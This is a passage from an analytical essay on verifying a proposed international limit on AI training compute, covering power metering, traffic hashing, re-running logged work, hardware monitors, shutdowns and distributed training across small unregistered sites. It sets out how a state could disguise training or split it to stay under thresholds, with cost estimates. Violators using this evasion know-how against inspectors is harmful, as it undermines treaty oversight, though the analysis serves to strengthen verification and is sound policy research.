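The crudest check is to switch the chips off. According to *notes on software based compute usage verification*, inspectors can confirm this by visiting huge data centres and seeing whether they are using a lot of power and cooling. Scher and Thiergart would disconnect the backup supply as well as the main one, and they rate the method as highly feasible with less than a year of preparation. It proves that the chips aren't training anything and reveals nothing about the owner's models. But it also stops all permitted use and would shut down any ordinary computers on the same supply.

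If the chips stay on, a government could let inspectors read the code they run. This needs no new technology, and it would still work if AI developers switched to completely different methods. But it would reveal code that the owner wants to keep secret, so Scher and Thiergart suggest using inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with their home country. They warn that inspectors may still struggle to confirm that the code they see is the code the chips are running.

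Cameras are less intrusive, and data centres already have them, though foreign inspectors would probably want to install their own. The footage can show that nobody has removed chips, added new ones or changed the cabling, but not what the chips are computing.

### Limits on communication

The cabling matters because training and inference use it differently. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips constantly exchange large updates to the model. In inference, a few dozen chips can answer questions by themselves and send out only text. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links to everything outside it. Inspectors would examine the networking equipment and watch it with cameras, without seeing any code. Most of the equipment already exists, and they again expect preparation to take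 less than a year. The main drawback is that slow links could rule out permitted work with images or video.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, needs little communication between servers, so these limits slow it less than they slow pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of data. Researchers have proposed several remedies, any one of which might be enough against current methods. Inspectors could demand proof that permitted work uses more than 95% of a server's computing power or memory. They could have the servers' memory wiped every few minutes and let the owner reload only approved models. Or they could reproduce the servers' outputs so precisely that less than 0.01% of the traffic could contain anything undeclared. These percentages are rough estimates, and better training methods could make them too lax.

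Re-running outputs requires a reliable record of what went in and out. A network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable, can provide one, but according to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), taps work only if they intercept all or almost all communication. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway designed to sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes, while the owner stores the data and can't change it later without breaking the match. If inspectors ask about a particular record, the owner must send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to them.

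The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway would stop an owner from sending the results of hidden work out through the cables, but inspectors would need more taps on the cables between servers to see the hidden work itself.

### What a power meter can show

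A sensor on a power cable reveals much less about the owner's secrets. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200, the successor to the H100, and made hundreds of five-second recordings. They trained and ran 17 open models and ran 25 kinds of non-AI program. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training stood out mainly because of the brief phase in each step when the chip updates the model.

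Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised the training in four ways. They tested the software on each disguise after preparing it only for the other three, to imitate an inspector who meets an unfamiliar trick. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but it caught the fourth only 48 to 88% of the time, depending on the model, until an extra rule raised that to at least 98%. The disguises reduced the speed of training by 28 to 69%. Even the one that slowed training most made it take only about three times as long, far less than the hundredfold delay that Scher and Thiergart want. So the method is only useful if it catches the disguise, and a state could invent disguises that nobody has tested.

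Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the opposite approach, recording permitted work and treating anything different as suspicious. Scher and Thiergart had suggested a version of this in 2024. An inspector would read the code during the recording to confirm that the work was permitted, and would afterwards need only the meter. On a single H200, Kimpson's monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

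The method depends on a recording of permitted work that is complete and free of training. When Kimpson recorded only one kind of permitted work, the alarm sounded almost constantly while the chip was idle, so inspectors would at least know that something was wrong. When training contaminated the recording, the monitor could miss later training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors must therefore see the code at least once to make sure the recording contains no training.

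False alarms would also be a problem at scale. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for many at once, since a large training run occupies many chips. Kimpson's experiment used one small model on one chip, so it can't show how well that would work.

Power readings are worse at showing how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much hidden work a trustworthy meter could rule out if inspectors already knew that the declared work had run. This is difficult because the energy used per operation varies. On Nvidia's older A100 chip, an operation used between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the precision of the numbers. Even at a fixed precision of 16 bits,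 it used between 1.1 and 2.2 picojoules, depending mostly on the data. The same total could therefore come from a few operations that each used a lot of energy or from many that each used little.

Hidden work needs both spare energy and spare time. If the declared work uses a fraction h of the chip's 16-bit capacity, the measurements leave enough unexplained energy for hidden work equal to about 2.14h + 0.26 of that capacity. The 0.26 reflects uncertainty about how much power the chip draws when idle. The spare time allows up to 2(1 − h), because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The smaller of these two amounts is the limit on hidden work. It is greatest when h is 0.42, where both equal 1.16, so in the worst case the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to about 116% of the chip's full 16-bit capacity.

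This is an upper bound, and a real violator might not reach it. In a practical test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The bound falls to 0.34 if inspectors re-run the declared work to measure how much energy it needs, but they would also have to know the chip's clock speed, and no method of observing that is ready for use. With further assumptions about the chip's idle power and the kind of work someone might hide, the bound falls to 0.059. If that fraction held across a site with 100,000 H100s, the hidden work could still exceed the Strict Threshold in two days. Measurements on single A100s may not scale this way, but power metering alone is clearly not enough to account for how chips are used.

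### Re-running a sample

Repeating some of the logged work is a stronger check. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that inspectors verify training this way. The owner would record everything needed to repeat a job, including the code, data, random numbers and regular snapshots of the model. Inspectors would pick small segments at random, and a trusted computer would repeat each one from the snapshot before it and compare the results. The same method works for inference, where the computer repeats a request and compares the answers.

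Suppose the log contains k false segments and inspectors check each segment with probability p. They miss a given false segment with probability 1 − p, and all k with probability (1 − p)^k. They therefore catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For example, 1,000 H100s need about 280 hours to reach 10^24 FLOP. If each segment covers an hour's work by all 1,000 chips, the owner has to falsify 280 segments to hide the run. Inspectors who check 1% of segments have a 94% chance of catching at least one false one, and checking 2% raises the chance to more than 99%. With smaller segments, inspectors can check a smaller share. If each segment covers an hour on a single server with eight chips, the same run needs about 35,000 false segments, and inspectors who check only one in 10,000 have a 97% chance of catching at least one.

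The number of checks need not grow with the size of the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing an owner who misreports 0.1% of records, however many records there are. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 0.1% of the work is the output of 100 chips, which would need 117 days to reach the Strict Threshold. A few thousand checks every few months could therefore catch a violation this small.

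All these figures assume that inspectors choose segments at random after the owner can no longer change the log, that the log correctly states how much work the chips did, and that a false segment always fails the check. Random choice is easy to arrange, but the total amount of work is harder to confirm, because an accurate entry can still leave something out. Scher and Thiergart give the example of chips that repeat some calculations to save memory. An owner might declare a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Inspectors who re-ran the job would get the right answer but still not know whether the extra operations had served the declared job or another one, so they also need a way to measure the total.

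Until recently, it was also doubtful whether a false segment would reliably fail. Computers round off as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends partly on how busy the server is. *DiFR* (2025) therefore predicts that inspectors will still need statistical tests where operators use a mixture of chips and software. A dishonest operator could hide some things within any small differences that inspectors tolerate.

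*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) largely removes this problem for inference. With the same type of chip and the same software, repeated runs matched to the last bit, except in some compressed models. The owner only has to record fixed details of the hardware and software, and how many requests the chip was processing together. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip, so inspectors don't need identical hardware. Each re-run then either passes or fails. An earlier way of getting identical results slowed servers by about 20%, while this one causes almost no slowdown. But the experiments only covered Nvidia chips, and inspectors in China would need something similar for Huawei's.

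### A computer that both sides trust

The owner must believe that the machine doing the re-running won't leak the model, and the inspectors must believe that the owner hasn't tampered with the machine. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a "mutually verified" data centre that each side could examine before it ran any checks. Other data centres would contain simple, single-purpose verification devices. The shared centre would process the sensitive records privately, so inspectors could learn whether the work was legal without seeing its contents.

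Harack and colleagues assume that developers can train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better methods rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to regulate even that. On these pessimistic assumptions, they conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

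The history of arms control suggests that those years would be difficult. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya recalls that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed. A manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding components or changing its layout, and even an electron microscope may not reveal it. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed therefore contains no processor that both sides have to trust. An optical splitter lets the owner see everything sent to the inspectors and check that it contains only correct hashes.

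*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, applies the same caution to re-running. In its design, taps collect the evidence, and separate machines with no outside connection evaluate a random sample. This design is probably more realistic for the next few years than a chip that both countries certify as clean, though each side would still have to guard the isolated machines.

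### Monitors built into the hardware

A more precise option is to build monitoring into the chips or attach it to them. Scher and Thiergart favour a secure processor beside each AI chip, with both inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could count operations, compare the chip's memory with the owner's log or block unapproved work. In principle, this would prove more than any external sensor while revealing very little. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that such hardware was two to five years away, although engineers might design and test one version for existing chips in less than two years.

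*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in operation counters that owners can't falsify, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. One design would take up less than 1% of an H100, so space on the chip isn't the obstacle. H100s already count their operations, but Nvidia designed those counters to help engineers find faults, and a determined owner could easily manipulate them. Ansari argues that a treaty only needs hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, as in nuclear inspections, and not hardware that nobody can break into.

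Current chips cannot do even that. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), manufacturers do not design the security features of commercial AI chips to withstand physical attack. Under the agreement, the potential attacker would have the chips in its own building.

Another possibility is to make chips that can run models but can't train them. MIRI notes that the market for chips specialised in inference has grown since 2024. These chips would probably be inefficient for pre-training, but a determined state might be able to use them anyway. Chips that prevented training would have to be designed for that purpose, which Scher and Thiergart expected to take one to four years.

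### How ready the methods are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors backed by re-running computations, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A complete version of any layer could verify compliance alone, so a violator would have to defeat all six at once. The sensors would help inspectors check the log's totals against an estimate of how much work the data centre could have done.

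The layers that rely on people need little preparation, but they depend on how many staff know about a violation and how loyal those staff are. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure have advanced substantially. They also aim to detect larger violations than MIRI does, involving thousands of chips over several months. Five thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 4 × 10^25 operations, forty times the Strict Threshold. Their guarded optimism therefore doesn't necessarily apply to MIRI's agreement.

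The table compares Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024 with the state of each method in 2026.

| Method | Feasibility | Preparation needed | Progress by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching chips off | High | Under 1 year | Possible with existing equipment |
| Limits on communication | High | Under 1 year | Possible with existing equipment, but weaker against reinforcement learning |
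| Power recordings with temporary code access | High | Under 2 years | Laboratory tests on single chips |
| Re-running a sample | Medium | 1–5 years | Exact re-runs of inference on some Nvidia chips |
| Inference-only chips | Medium | 1–4 years | Specialised chips on sale, but some might still train models |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Medium | 2–5 years | Still in need of basic development, according to Ansari |

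The research has moved faster than the engineering. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a status report in which Amodo finds significant progress in the algorithms for re-running, but rates server security, the reliable installation of taps and physical audits as "not on track". Nobody had started systematically trying to defeat the re-running systems either. Until specialists have tried and failed, good laboratory results are weak evidence that the systems would withstand a state's attempts to defeat them.

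### Shutdown as a last resort

If the agreement took effect tomorrow, governments would have to make up for the missing technology by giving inspectors more access. Cameras, limits on communication, resident inspectors who could read code, and re-running a growing amount of the computation would make large-scale cheating at a registered site risky, but they would not come close to accounting for 99.97% of its chip-hours.

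Shutdown closes that gap, because a chip without power can't train anything, however well its owner disguised the work. Inspectors can also confirm that a chip has no power without learning any secrets. Checking chip use is therefore sound in principle, as long as inspectors can insist on shutdown wherever the other checks leave serious doubt. The objection that inspectors can't tell training from inference then becomes an objection to how much permitted work the shutdowns would stop.

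Closing the data centres would be very expensive. At around $25,000 per H100-equivalent, the world's 20 million are worth something like $500 billion. Most would be nearly worthless after the five years that Harack and colleagues allow for building a proper system, and everyone would lose the services they provide in the meantime. Governments could reduce the loss by closing only the sites where inspectors lack full access. Even so, a government facing such losses would be tempted to accept doubtful evidence to keep its data centres open, and the guarantee holds only if governments reject such evidence.

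Chips that are switched off can be switched on again. If a government expelled the inspectors and restored power to 100,000 H100s, the chips could pass the Strict Threshold in three hours. The other side would know about the breach almost immediately, so verification would have worked, but that side would have very little time to respond. Destroying the chips would remove that danger but would also permanently end all their permitted uses.

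## Training spread over many small sites

Inspectors don't visit clusters of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer, because the owners don't have to register them. Someone could therefore try to get around the training limit by training one model across many such clusters connected over the internet. The agreement forbids this, since it counts chips working on the same job as one cluster wherever they are. But inspectors can only enforce that rule if they notice that the sites are working together.

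*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this tactic "compute structuring" and warns that it would make training harder to detect and shut down. The paper distinguishes distributed training, which uses several clusters, from decentralised training, which pools contributions from a community. A secret run would presumably be distributed, with one organisation in charge, but most of the public evidence comes from decentralised projects. A MIRI study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), estimates what a secret run would cost.

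### Why the chips are normally together

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own batch of data. It calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each of the model's adjustable numbers, or parameters, to reduce the errors. The groups average their gradients and all make the same change to their copies before the next step.

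The gradient is about as large as the model, so for a model with 72.7 billion parameters at four bytes each, it is 291 gigabytes. Sending that once over a 100-megabit internet connection takes six and a half hours. A run of this size needs more than 100,000 steps, so sending the gradient at every step would alone take over 70 years. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* gives 5,000 years for a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, on home connections.

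Large models also don't fit on one chip, so engineers split them up. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the chip with the next layers. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the networks that data centres build for this traffic. Chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and separate servers exchange tens of gigabytes per second, with delays of a few millionths of a second. Internet connections are around a thousand times slower than the links between servers, and their delays range from hundredths to tenths of a second.

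The chips also have to stay synchronised, so one faulty chip can stop the rest. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A data centre can replace a faulty chip and restart from a saved copy of the model, but that is much harder when the chips belong to strangers who can disconnect at any time.

### Doing more work between exchanges

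Low-communication training lets each site work alone for longer between data exchanges. In local SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model), each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps, and then the sites average their parameters. If H is 50, they exchange data a fiftieth as often as they would if they averaged after every step. The drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges.

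In DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, M sites each train a copy of the model from the same parameters θ, and site m reaches θ_m after H steps. DiLoCo then calculates the average change, Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θ_m), and treats it as a gradient. It also applies momentum, so each update continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. Douillard and colleagues, who introduced DiLoCo in 2023, found that this produced much better models than plain averaging.

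DiLoCo still sends the whole model at once, so it needs a fast connection for a short time. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and sends them in turn while the sites keep training.

All these versions make every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) removes this restriction. A central program merges updates as soon as a minimum number of sites have sent theirs, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, a conventional system that could continue with fewer chips did useful work 40% of the time, while one divided into 16 independent groups did so 86% of the time. Inspectors therefore could not stop a run by closing one site.

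The method also works outside simulations. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four U.S. regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Those speeds are far below the agreement's limit of 25 gigabits per second, so only its broader clause about chips that work on the same job would have covered this run.

### The largest public run

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public training run over the internet, which trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, just under half the Strict Threshold.

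Each participant, or peer, trained for 30 steps before sharing its changes. It then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, each rounded to 2 bits, and added most of what it had left out to the next round. Each value also needed 12 bits to mark its position, so a block of 4,096 changes shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. That reduces the 291 gigabytes in the earlier example to 2. Because peers share only once every 30 steps, more than 70 years of sending falls to about six days, although each peer also has to download the others' updates. According to Rahman, the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing.

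Covenant-72B performed about as well as a model trained in a single data centre. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 67.1%, while Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6% despite training on nearly twice as many tokens. Llama 2 did better on some other tests. However, Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, calls Covenant-72B "a bit old fashioned" for 2026.

Lidin and colleagues required each peer training Covenant-72B to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together equal about 18 H100s. Every peer would therefore have been a covered cluster on its own, so Covenant-72B doesn't show that training could be spread over unregistered clusters. Clark counts about 20 peers, which is a small number of sites to find.

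No public run since then has demonstrably used more computation. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a mid-2026 run of a larger model than Covenant-72B, with 100 billion parameters. It used 48 single A100 chips in five American data centres and trained at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. But the developers stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money, having used about 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a seven-hundredth of Covenant's total. An earlier system, DiLoCoX, handled 107 billion parameters in 2025, but 0G, the company promoting it, describes it as a training framework, not a finished model.

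The Agora project is a better test of small sites. Avraham and colleagues trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, using 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Each machine held only part of the model. The system was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s, even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during training. The training run used about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the Monitored Threshold but a fortieth of the Strict Threshold.

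Covenant-72B's developers used Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computing power. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported plans to train a much larger model on the same part of the network. The model that came out in August, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, had only 8.6 billion parameters. It scored 75.3% on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B, with about an eighth of the parameters.

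Contestants produced Teutonic-I by taking the best version so far, training it on their own hardware and submitting the result. They didn't have to exchange gradients, so they needed even less communication than DiLoCo requires. But only 203 of 2,163 contests produced a new best version, which suggests that much of the work was wasted. The model's documentation doesn't give the total computation, so Teutonic-I could conceivably have used more than Covenant-72B.

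### What a banned run would cost

Rahman goes well beyond these experiments by using a simulator to estimate how much hardware a wealthy violator would need. In the simulation, each site has at most 16 H100-equivalents and a 100-megabit connection with a delay of a tenth of a second. The violator has 740 days, and inspectors are looking for signs of the run. Rahman models only pre-training, because the later stages are easier to spread out.

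The 740 days come from a formula for the longest training run worth doing. If a run takes too long, someone who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will finish first. The limit is one divided by the combined growth rate of the three. At today's rates, it is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under the agreement chips would improve by 6% a year and methods by 50%, while spending would grow by 3%, which extends the limit to about two years. A successful halt would give violators more time, because a slow secret run would not become obsolete as quickly.

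The simulator reduces the number of operations in two stages. An efficiency factor, η, accounts for the losses from spreading out the work:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

- η_H is the loss from exchanging data only every H steps. It equals 1 − α log₁₀ H, where α is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters. At H = 50, the loss is about 9%.
- η_comp is the loss from compressing the updates. Rahman puts this at 1%, based on Covenant-72B.
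- η_rep is the loss from averaging copies that have learned from different data. It ranges from 10 to 85% and is the largest loss in most of the runs.
- η_act applies only when several sites share one copy of the model and have to compress the activations they send each other.

A quality factor, χ, then accounts for the model's size. For any amount of computation, some balance of parameters and training data produces the best model. Small sites lack the memory for a large model, so the violator has to train a small one on far too much data. An ordinary data centre could produce an equally good model with fewer operations.

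The table gives Rahman's cheapest configuration for each target. The costs cover hardware only. The FLOP figures give the equivalent amount of computation in one data centre, before and after the quality adjustment.

| Target | Sites | H100-equivalents | Memory per site | Cost | FLOP before quality adjustment | FLOP after quality adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 32 | 1,280 GB | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
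| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 112 | 2,304 GB | $6.3 million | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | 544 | 2,304 GB | $31 million | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 1,616 | 2,304 GB | $91 million | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | 9,850 | 4,000 GB | $441 million | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| GPT-5 | 2,880 | 46,080 | 1,280 GB | $2.3 billion | 6.6 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 75,296 | 1,280 GB | $3.8 billion | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

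The penalties become severe by the last row, where the chips perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. Multiplying by an η of 0.39 leaves 1.0 × 10^26. The model has only 180 billion parameters and trains on 51 times as much data as would be ideal, so χ is 0.21. Multiplying by χ leaves a quality-adjusted total of 2.1 × 10^25, about the same as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Spending $3.8 billion instead of $2.3 billion raises that total by only about a tenth.

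The chips would also be idle most of the time. The smaller cases imply that Rahman's chips run at 40% of their theoretical speed, but in the two largest cases they run at only about a fifteenth of that rate, presumably because they wait for activations to cross slow connections. At the 40% rate, about 400 H100s in one building could train an equally good model in the same two years. A government that could hide such a building would have little reason to spread 75,000 chips over thousands of sites.

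Rahman nevertheless concludes that distributed training could produce models "as capable as current frontier models". The results don't support this very well, because the run that matches GPT-5's 6.6 × 10^25 operations is equivalent to less than a third of that after the quality adjustment. Rahman points out that the adjustment is too harsh for models trained on slightly more data than ideal, because developers often prefer a smaller model that is cheaper to run. But that doesn't apply to this run, which uses 51 times the ideal amount of data.

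The cheapest run is more worrying for the agreement, and it hardly depends on low-communication training. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a single unregistered cluster would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At Rahman's 40%, it would take two and a half years, or about 19 months with a second cluster. The weakness comes mainly from the agreement's own numbers, which allow enough unregistered hardware in one place to break the training limit slowly.

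### How far the estimates go beyond experiments

The simulator's main efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. Rahman extrapolates them to models 10 to 300 times as large and to as many as 250 times the number of copies. The 10^26 run is about 200 times as large as Covenant-72B. Rahman is confident that distributed training can cross the proposed thresholds but accepts that the exact figures are very uncertain above 10^26.

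The effect of sharing one copy of the model between sites is especially uncertain. With eight sites per copy and pessimistic assumptions about compressed activations, the quality-adjusted total for 2,000 sites falls by 49%. The quality adjustment relies on a formula fitted to training runs of up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP and could be wrong in either direction.

Some of the assumptions favour the violator. The largest runs would need tens of trillions of different tokens, more than anyone has collected from the open web. The simulator also assumes every site reports on time. A violator who feared discovery might not risk a two-year run. Rahman says the thresholds would still be within reach in six months. In the cheapest case, that would require more hardware, since two clusters would get only about a third of the way to 10^24 in that time.

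Other assumptions have turned out to be too cautious. Rahman originally assumed that sites could compress their updates by a factor of 16, and raised this to 150 after Covenant-72B achieved 146 with negligible loss of quality. A run of 10^24 FLOP is only twice the size of Covenant-72B, and the 10^25 case needs 34 copies, not much more than the experiments used. The estimates for these two sizes are therefore fairly credible, while the 10^26 estimate is closer to an informed guess.

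### The memory limit

The agreement originally counted only computing power, so an owner could choose chips with a lot of memory for their speed and not have to register them. A site with 50 of Nvidia's older A100s is just under the limit on computing power but has 4,000 gigabytes of memory, more than three times as much as 16 H100s. The extra memory allows a larger model, which avoids much of the quality penalty.

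In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced that the definition of a covered cluster now also includes any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. According to Rahman, this reduces the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. Ordinary research workstations and servers with eight H100s remain well below the limit, so the change would affect few legitimate owners.

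MIRI said the change "nearly doubles the cost" of secretly training frontier-scale models. Rahman's paper, published a month later, puts the increase at roughly 50% for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. That would raise the cost from $31 million to about $46 million, which would not deter a government or a large company.

The new rule may make no difference to the largest runs. Rahman's cheapest configurations for GPT-5's scale and for 10^26 already use sites with exactly 1,280 gigabytes. The rule covers only sites with more than that, so it can't make these runs more expensive. It affects runs in the middle of the range, from DeepSeek-V3 to Llama 3.1-405B.

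MIRI and Rahman also expect violators to need about five times as many sites. Rahman specifies that this is for a model of equal quality. Since sites of either kind cost roughly the same, a model of equal quality should cost several times as much. The 50% figure presumably refers to running the same number of operations and getting a worse model. The extra sites may help enforcement more than the extra cost does, because the violator needs more buildings and staff.

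The cheapest run at 10^24 FLOP also complies with the memory limit. Each of its two sites has 16 H100s, which puts it exactly at the limits on computing power and memory (1,280 gigabytes). The new definition therefore would not stop a violator from exceeding the Strict Threshold with $1.6 million of unregistered hardware. Halving both limits, to eight H100s and 640 gigabytes, would probably double the number of sites to four, which would make the breach more awkward but not prevent it.

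### Finding the sites

Rahman rates countermeasures by how well they would work against governments and against everyone else, and by how much they would burden people who follow the rules.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
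| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

None of them rates better than medium against a state. A chip registry is especially useful because spreading out the work requires more chips.

Slow connections would make distributed training much more expensive. Rahman estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $13 million with connections of one gigabit per second, $31 million at 100 megabits, $119 million at 30 and $2.8 billion at 10. Governments could hardly impose such speeds on the public, but inspectors could impose them inside registered data centres. Scher and Thiergart's proposal to divide data centres into pods with slow links between them could therefore still work. The links would have to be very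 slow, because a pod of 128 chips can do much more computation between exchanges of data than a site with 16.

Monitoring internet traffic works poorly against low-communication training, which needs less bandwidth than an average American household connection provides. Ansari reports that software for recognising training also becomes less accurate when a developer spreads the work across several cloud companies, and that a customer whom one company turns away can divide the work among others. Cloud companies would have to share their records to see the whole run.

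Investigators could also search financial records. Rahman compares a violator to someone who splits a bank transfer into sums too small to report, a practice banks and tax authorities already know how to look for. Private companies in market economies would find it hard to buy hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips without leaving such records. Two sites with 16 chips each would be much harder to notice, and so would a government that already owned the hardware.

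MIRI argues that secrecy would be very difficult because a violator would need "tens of thousands of nodes", with technicians visiting each one. Rahman's figures are much lower, at 4,706 sites for the largest run and 34 for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Even five times 34 would be only 170 sites. The risk of informers is therefore a strong deterrent to very large runs, but a weaker one to smaller runs that still break the treaty's limits. If inspectors found one site, it might contain evidence of the others. Rahman recommends inspecting all suspected sites at the same time, because systems like Decoupled DiLoCo could keep training after inspectors closed one.

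### Whether a ban needs control of all computing

Milton Mueller, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes a broader objection in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024). He argues that AI is a product of computing devices, networks, data and software, not a separate technology, and that nobody can draw a clear line between governing AI and governing all four. He says proposals that try to do so are either unworkable or require "extraordinary centralizations of power". In *It's just distributed computing*, he concludes that governing AI "means total control of distributed computing". He would regulate particular uses of machine learning instead.

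The usual reply is that advanced AI needs a very small and unusual part of the world's computing equipment. An article in Lawfare argues that governments can detect AI computing power, deny people access to it and measure it, because training advanced systems takes tens of thousands of specialised chips from very few suppliers. *What role can compute play in AI governance?*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, puts AI chips at about one in 400,000 of all chips produced. A government that tracked every AI chip would still leave nearly all phones, cars and office computers alone.

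The reply is convincing for systems that need tens of thousands of AI chips. It is weaker for MIRI's agreement, because a violator can reach 10^24 FLOP with 32 chips. The agreement also covers more of Mueller's four areas than the reply suggests, since it restricts some software research and takes into account whether chips in different places are connected, but it does this only for a narrow range of work.

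Mueller's alternative doesn't answer the argument for a ban. Rules about how people use AI can deal with discrimination or fraud, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, building a superintelligence is dangerous whatever its owner intends. Someone who thinks they are wrong has a much better reason to prefer Mueller's approach.

Mueller's objection would become stronger if violators could use ordinary hardware. At the rate the Agora project achieved, its 330 machines would need more than four years to reach the Strict Threshold, and they were training a model far smaller than the leading ones. Hundreds of machine owners might also talk about such a run. But if consumer graphics cards became powerful enough to train a dangerous system, governments would have to track gaming computers as well, and the agreement would start to resemble the total control he describes.

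## Falling compute needs and the training limit

MIRI's agreement caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP, but developers' methods keep improving, so the same amount of compute produces a better model each year. A fixed cap therefore allows increasingly capable models even if everyone obeys it. Violators also need fewer and fewer chips to build any given system, until a dangerous cluster is too small to find.

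Koopmanschap and Barten use "enforcement breaking point" to mean the point at which falling compute needs make a control stop working. They expect the search for hidden chips to reach it first. They see no such point for checks on registered chips, because inspectors monitor all of those anyway, although costs rise as more owners become able to cheat.

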